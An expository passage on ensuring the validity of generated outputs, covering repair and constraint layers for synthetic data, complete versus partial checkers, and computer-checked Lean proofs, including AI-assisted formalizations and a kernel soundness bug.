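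For the candidate to have an even chance of being smooth, the share of non-smooth outputs would have to fall to about 1.2 in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take about 2.5 million spot checks without a failure, or more than a year and a half of computing at 22 seconds each, so it is far easier to check the one candidate.

### Discarding, repairing and building in constraints

When every output must be valid, the simplest remedy is to check them all and discard the failures. This works for any property with a complete checker and leaves coverage unchanged. However, if a fraction v of outputs is valid, each valid object takes 1/v attempts on average, which is impractical when v is small. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, tested five generators of tabular data, such as synthetic patient records, on five datasets. In 13 of the 25 combinations, more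 than half the records broke known rules about the data, and in five of those, every record did.

Discarding invalid samples doesn't work when the rule is an exact equation between continuous quantities. For example, the charges of the atoms in a neutral molecule must add up to zero, but if a network samples each charge separately, the sum will practically never be exactly zero.

The second remedy is to repair invalid outputs. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) built a "constraint layer" that does this for any set of linear inequalities. Suppose a record contains a maximum and a minimum reading, where the maximum must be at least the minimum and the minimum must be above 5. The layer corrects the values one at a time. If it started with the maximum and left it at 3, no permitted value would remain for the minimum. So before generation begins,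 the method combines the two rules into a third, that the maximum must also be above 5. If the smallest step allowed is 0.1, a raw record of (3, 3) then becomes (5.1, 5.1), and (7, 3) becomes (7, 5.1).

Deriving such rules in advance solves the problem that makes ordinary sequence models unreliable, because the layer can use them to determine at every step which values still allow a valid completion.

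Repair leaves records that already obey the rules unchanged, so it does not reduce coverage. But it distorts the proportions, because it moves invalid records onto or just inside the edge of the permitted region. On one dataset, some generators broke the rules in more than 95% of their records, so nearly all of their repaired data would lie on or near that edge.

The smallest change is also not always the most plausible one. *Learning Deep Generative Models under Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the distribution to values that satisfy the equation, then samples from it. For example, if two charges must add up to zero, a network's independent estimates might be 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the charges each method produces from these estimates, and how probable that result is under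 the network's distribution, relative to the most probable result possible.

| Method | First charge | Second charge | Relative probability density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overall change | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.45 |
| Constraint layer, first charge fixed first | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Constraint layer, second charge fixed first | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Restricting the distribution | 0.23 | −0.23 | 1 |

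Restricting the distribution moves the less certain charge nine times as far as the other, because its variance is nine times as large. The constraint layer does almost as well if it fixes the more certain charge first, but very badly in the other order. Stoian and colleagues recognise that the order matters and choose it to minimise changes to the quantities that the network models best.

Li, Sahu and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, a type of generator that samples from a compressed representation. Its log-likelihood (higher is better) was −22.4 without constraints, −34.5 with a constraint layer and −21.5 with their own method. But their method handles only linear equations and relies on the algebra of normal distributions.

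The third remedy is to build the constraint into the model during training, so that the network can adapt to it. Stoian and colleagues' layer can also be used this way, and they found that it made the synthetic data up to 6.5% more useful or realistic. Stoian and Giunchiglia extended the approach to rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". In one of their examples, a value must lie between x₁ and x₄, and must also be either at most x₂ or at least x₃. If x₁ to x₄ are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the permitted values run from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and the layer moves a raw value of 2.3 to 2 and one of 2.8 to 3. The earlier layer could not express this rule, because linear inequalities alone always define a region without gaps.

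The extra rules must first be derived by combining constraints in pairs, and the number of rules can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of original constraints.

Some constraints on polytopes are easy to build in. A generator can choose every row but the last freely, then set the last row to minus the sum of the others. If the rows span the space, weights of 1 on every row certify that the region is bounded. The hexagon used earlier fits this scheme, but the seven-dimensional polytope with the last row (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6) doesn't, because its rows add up to (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6). No change of coordinates can turn this sum into zero, so the generator would guarantee boundedness but could never produce that polytope.

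Smoothness is much harder to build in, because no fixed set of linear inequalities in the entries expresses it. Repair requires a slow search. Trying every one-entry change to a failed eight-dimensional matrix would take almost an hour, whereas drawing and checking new outputs yields a valid polytope every 54 seconds on average. Discarding failed outputs is clearly the best of the three remedies for this generator.

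### Complete and partial checkers

With a complete checker, the way a generator works affects how many attempts it needs and which objects it can find, but not whether an accepted object is valid. The refutation of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 is an example. The conjecture, posed by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that move points of space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it never sends two points to the same place.

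As the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample after the mathematician Levent Alpöge set it the task. With u standing for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = u³z + u(3u + 1)y²

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3x(3u + 1)y²

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, as differentiation confirms. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. It meets a condition that can be tested near each point but lacks invertibility, the global property that was supposed to follow.

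The map was surprising enough to deserve suspicion, but a few lines of algebra confirm it. This check works whether the model reasoned its way to the map or found it by chance.

How a generator works matters much more when only partial checks exist. Checking bond lengths and collisions can reject some bad drug poses, but confidence that the rest would bind has to come from evidence about the model. If the model has learned the same conditions that the checks test, passing them adds almost no evidence that a pose would bind. The tests in the previous section, such as mutating a binding site, are then among the few sources of evidence other than a laboratory experiment.

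Retraining a model on outputs that have passed only a partial check is also risky. CYTransformer could safely retrain on its own outputs because software confirmed every triangulation. If Nødland's transformer had retrained on outputs checked only for being bounded and having whole-number corners, 351 of the 755 new examples (46%) would have been invalid, and the model would have learned to produce similar invalid outputs.

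### Proofs checked by computer

A mathematical proof can also consist of plausible steps and still fail as a whole. A step may apply a theorem whose conditions aren't all met, or a sign may be wrong in a long calculation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, whereas the proof checker Lean requires every one. Because of these gaps, readers can miss such errors. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

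Formalisation therefore makes a proof's validity easier to check by changing how the proof is represented. A program can test each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, and if every step passes, the proof is valid. Writing a formal proof is much harder than checking one.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much can go unchecked in human proofs. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, and few people could check more than a part of it. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) describes a historical project that examines the roles of trust and consensus in work on this scale.

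In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, or almost 2,900 lines per page of the original. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough to need resolving.

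The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. A theorem can usually survive a flawed proof if someone finds another route to it. An invalid polytope can't be saved this way, because the polytope itself is what someone wanted.

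Proofs written by AI contain similar mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, some with code for the proof checker Lean. By mid-November, three papers without Lean code had been withdrawn because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

Proof checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N by 3N + 1 always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written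 checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers released a correction within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

The selection problem from the search for smooth polytopes also arises here. A bug that almost never affects ordinary proofs can account for most "proofs" of false statements, because a search for something the checker will accept can find the bug when no real proof exists. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers help much, since he knows of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura replies that they do offer protection, because this false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

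Lean has since added four more checkers, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, meaning it cannot accept a contradiction. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software compiling and running the checker works correctly.

Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it receives. Xena gives a simple example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This statement looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover the mistake when every attempt to prove the statement failed.

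A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem applied only to odd values of a, b and c, it would be trivially true, because aⁿ + bⁿ would be even and cⁿ would be odd. Lean would accept the short proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it was not Fermat's theorem.

Accepted code may also prove less than the accompanying paper claims. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the main result in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems.

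A correct formal theorem does not confirm every step of the written proof. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared Anthropic's formal proof with the papers it draws on. The final statement was correct, but some intermediate results were narrower than those in the papers or used different definitions. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a mismatch between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose in general, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve.

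The formal statement is easy to read for Fermat's theorem, but not for the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

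That evidence exposes some mistakes better than others. If a faulty definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and could have no valid proof. If a definition were so loose that it also covered other groups, the claim would still be true but weaker than intended, and Lean would accept a proof of it.
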